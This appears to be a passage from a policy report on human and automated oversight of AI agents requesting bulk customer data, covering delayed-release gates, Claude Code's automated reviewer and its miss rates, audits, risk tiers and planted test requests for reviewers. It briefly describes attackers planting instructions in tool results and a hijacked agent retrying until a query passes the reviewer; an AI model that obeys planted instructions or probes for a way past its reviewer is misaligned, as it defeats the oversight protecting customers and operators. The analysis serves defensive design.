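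Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, treat rate limits, like sandboxes, network restrictions and budget caps, as one of several nested layers that limit the damage when an approval step fails. They see the main difficulty as finding the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job.

With delayed release, the database runs the query, but the gate holds the result for a fixed time, such as four hours. The gate notifies the data-protection officer, who can cancel the release during that time. If she does nothing, the agent gets the records, so she doesn't have to respond to sound requests. She would catch the refund query on a day when she reads her notices, but would miss it if she were on holiday. A gate that refuses requests when nobody answers is safer, although it makes more work.

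This arrangement makes everyone wait, including the employee trying to warn customers about the battery. A better version would delay the large export but offer totals immediately. The manager would probably take the totals and cancel the export herself.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can examine every request without getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether the user has authorised each one. Anthropic first removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain instructions that an attacker planted.

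This design has a clear advantage for the refund query because the reviewer is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. By the same standard, a manager who asks why refunds have risen hasn't authorised an export of every customer's address. But the text of the query doesn't show that it matches 40,000 people, so the gate would have to give the reviewer that figure, as it would for a human reviewer.

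In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data out, and it missed 5.7 per cent. The 17 per cent miss rate for real excessive actions is less certain because the test included only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A manager's request to "find out everything you can about refunds" might cause the same error.

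The reviewer makes a quick first check, then takes a slower look at whatever it has flagged. The quick check alone missed only 6.6 per cent of excessive actions, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding the slower look cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. That trade-off makes sense for programmers, whose agents take thousands of actions. A retailer with 20 large reads a month should prefer the quick check alone, which would wrongly hold one or two of them.

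Anthropic explains that after a refusal, the agent looks for a safer approach. Claude Code stops the agent and brings in a person after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. An agent refused 40,000 records might well request monthly counts instead, which is what the retailer wants. But allowing retries also gives a hijacked agent several attempts to find a query that passes.

Another kind of automated reviewer predicts what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a model, built from the choices of about 200 people, that predicts whether a given person would share a given type of data. It combines a language model, which is given that person's past decisions, with a method that uses the decisions of people with similar preferences. Its predictions matched people's actual choices 85.1 per cent of the time, or 94.4 per cent among its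 most confident predictions. For people with no history, accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and a few past decisions improved it considerably.

A prediction can match a person's choice without protecting her. Participants in the same study often agreed to share data that the task didn't need, and an accurate model would repeat those mistakes. A model trained on the manager's past approvals would probably approve the refund query too, and the 40,000 customers would have had no say in what it learned. Prediction suits a personal assistant better, because a wrong guess there affects the person whose habits the model copied. Even so, one wrong decision in seven is a lot if the data are medical records.

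### Checking the log afterwards

A later audit delays nobody, and the auditor can spend an hour on a query that an approver would judge in seconds. She can also review many requests together, and the agent that pieced together salaries would be easier to recognise from its 30 reads in sequence than from any one of them. Blocked attempts are also useful evidence. According to IMDA, Terminal 3's payroll system records them in a log that nobody can alter.

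An audit comes too late to protect the customers in the first refund query, because the agent already has their records. If the retailer discovers that query and changes its rules, the audit protects them from the second one. Auditing takes the auditor's time and requires storing detailed logs, which are sensitive if they contain the data that agents retrieved.

### Where a large read falls in Dayos's tiers

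Companies can combine these controls and match them to the risk. Dayos, a Singapore-based business automation company, did this when it replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. Before the launch, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA reports that the replacement took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year.

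| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms, subject to biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30 per cent | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10 per cent | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

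The tiers depend mainly on severity and reversibility, so the refund query could fall at either end of the table. A query changes nothing in the database and leaves nothing to undo, so a person who scored it on that basis would put it with the password resets. If they counted the disclosure, they would rate the query severe and irreversible and bar the agent from running it at all.

The middle tier wouldn't protect the customers either. Dayos's agent checks logs and queries connected systems to diagnose a problem before it writes the proposal that an engineer reviews. A refund agent with the same design would read all 40,000 records before asking for permission to act.

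Dayos lets the agent handle access requests on the grounds that every action in that tier is reversible. But withdrawing access doesn't recover what someone has already copied. A request to see the customer database therefore doesn't belong in the automated tier, although a request to see one shared calendar may.

A company could fix the scheme by scoring each read on the data the agent would receive. The agent could retrieve totals automatically, would need approval before querying a large set of identifiable records, and could not retrieve passwords or protected addresses at all. MSD goes part of the way, since IMDA reports that the range of data an agent can reach is one factor in how closely MSD examines the agent before deployment.

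The order of the rules also matters. In the approval gate Huang and Zhou describe, software blocks anything a "deny" rule covers, then permits anything an "allow" rule covers, and sends only the rest to a person. A general rule allowing all reads would therefore let the refund query through without the manager seeing it.

### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA recommends that companies relying on human oversight regularly check that it still works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and quick responses may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

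Response times can reveal careless reviewing, since nobody can weigh the refund query in one second, but they can't prove that a review was careful. A manager who took four minutes may have studied the query, or she may have been doing something else. Once reviewers know that the company is timing them, they can wait before they click. A fast response is also sometimes right, for example when an agent asks for a file of passwords and the reviewer refuses at once.

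The search for unusual reviewers works only if most reviewers are careful. If 49 of the retailer's 50 managers approve everything, the analysis will flag the one who refuses.

A low override rate is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because it may mean either that the reviewer isn't checking requests properly or that the agent is reliable and makes few requests that should be refused. Planted test requests, also known as seeded requests, can distinguish between the two because the security team knows the right answer to each. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 3 per cent of real requests. The company gives each reviewer 30 planted requests that they should refuse and 50 that they should approve.

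| | Careful reviewer | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests refused | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Planted bad requests refused | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Planted sound requests refused | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Estimated bad requests per 1,000 real ones | 13 | 125 |
| Estimated bad requests approved per 1,000 real ones | 3 | About 110 |

The estimates in the last two rows come from this formula:

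d = (r − f) / (c − f)

Here d is the share of real requests that are bad, r is the override rate, c is the share of planted bad requests that the reviewer refused, and f is the share of planted sound requests that the reviewer refused. For the careful reviewer, d is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3 per cent. Her agent is fairly reliable, and she catches most of its mistakes. The other reviewer's agent makes bad requests far more often, and nobody could have learned this from the override rate alone.

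The estimates of d are rough. If both reviewers really refused 3 per cent of sound requests rather than 2 per cent, the same override rate would imply no bad requests at all. The catch rate is more dependable, because the gap between 24 of 30 and 3 of 30 is much too large to be due to chance.

Eighty test requests would be far too many for a manager who sees two real ones a month, so the retailer would have to pool results across managers. Suppose it sends 50 managers two unreasonable requests each over a year, and they refuse 60 of the 100. The company's true catch rate is then probably between 50 and 69 per cent, although it has learned little about any one manager. At three minutes each, answering the requests takes five hours of managers' time in total. Writing them takes longer, because each has to suit its recipient's work and look like something her agent would send. At an hour each,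 that comes to 100 hours a year, and the company also has to write some reasonable requests.

Some drawbacks of testing are harder to measure. A manager embarrassed by a test may start refusing sound requests, and colleagues may warn one another when a test is under way. Tests probably also keep people alert by making bad requests less rare. That is good for the customers, but alertness may fade when testing stops, so a company can't assume that its last score still holds.

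### A prescribed step or a measured result

A regulator could require a specific step, such as a person's approval for any retrieval of more than 1,000 customers' records. Or it could require a result, such as controls that stop at least 95 per cent of unreasonable requests for bulk data, and let each company choose how to achieve it.

Anthropic warns that overly prescriptive policies may lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. It has an interest in saying so, but a badly written approval rule could have that effect. For example, a rule that applied to every query reading 1,000 records inside the database would interrupt a monthly refund count that releases no names. A retailer that had built a safer system would still have to ask its managers to approve harmless totals.

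The main advantage of a prescribed step is that a regulator can check it. An inspector could send a query for 1,001 invented customers through a test copy of the system and see whether the gate holds it for approval. IMDA recommends that companies run a similar test before deployment, attempting forbidden actions to confirm that their restrictions work. The inspector could then compare the database's log with the gate's and ask about any large read that has no earlier approval. These checks might take a few days and would give a fairly clear answer, but a company whose reviewer approved every request in one second would still pass.

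To check a result, the regulator would need a set of test requests, agreement on which of them are unreasonable, and enough of them to support a conclusion. If a company stopped 59 out of 59 unreasonable requests, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the company stops more than 95 per cent of them in general. If one got through, the company would need to stop 92 out of 93 to meet the same standard. Showing a rate above 99 per cent with the same confidence would require stopping 299 out of 299.

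Many current controls might fail to meet a 95 per cent standard. Anthropic's paid testers refused far too few dangerous commands to meet it, and auto mode blocked only 89 per cent of the same commands, although neither test was about data requests. Software that blocked every large read would meet the standard, but it would also block the battery warning. The rule would therefore also need to limit the share of sound requests that a company refuses.

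The regulator would also have to decide who writes the tests. A company that wrote its own could choose easy ones, so an independent body should write them, keep them secret and change them often. That body would have little existing work to build on. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving, and it wants the government to help develop one.

Small companies would struggle to meet a rule based on measured results. A company with two large reads a month would have to review more test requests in a year than real ones. For now, a regulator would do better to require that software hold every large release of identifiable records until someone with authority lifts the hold, because the regulator can check this easily. It could also ask companies with many such requests to report their reviewers' scores on planted test requests. If an automated reviewer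 scored at least as well on the same tests without refusing more of the legitimate requests, the regulator could let it lift the hold instead.
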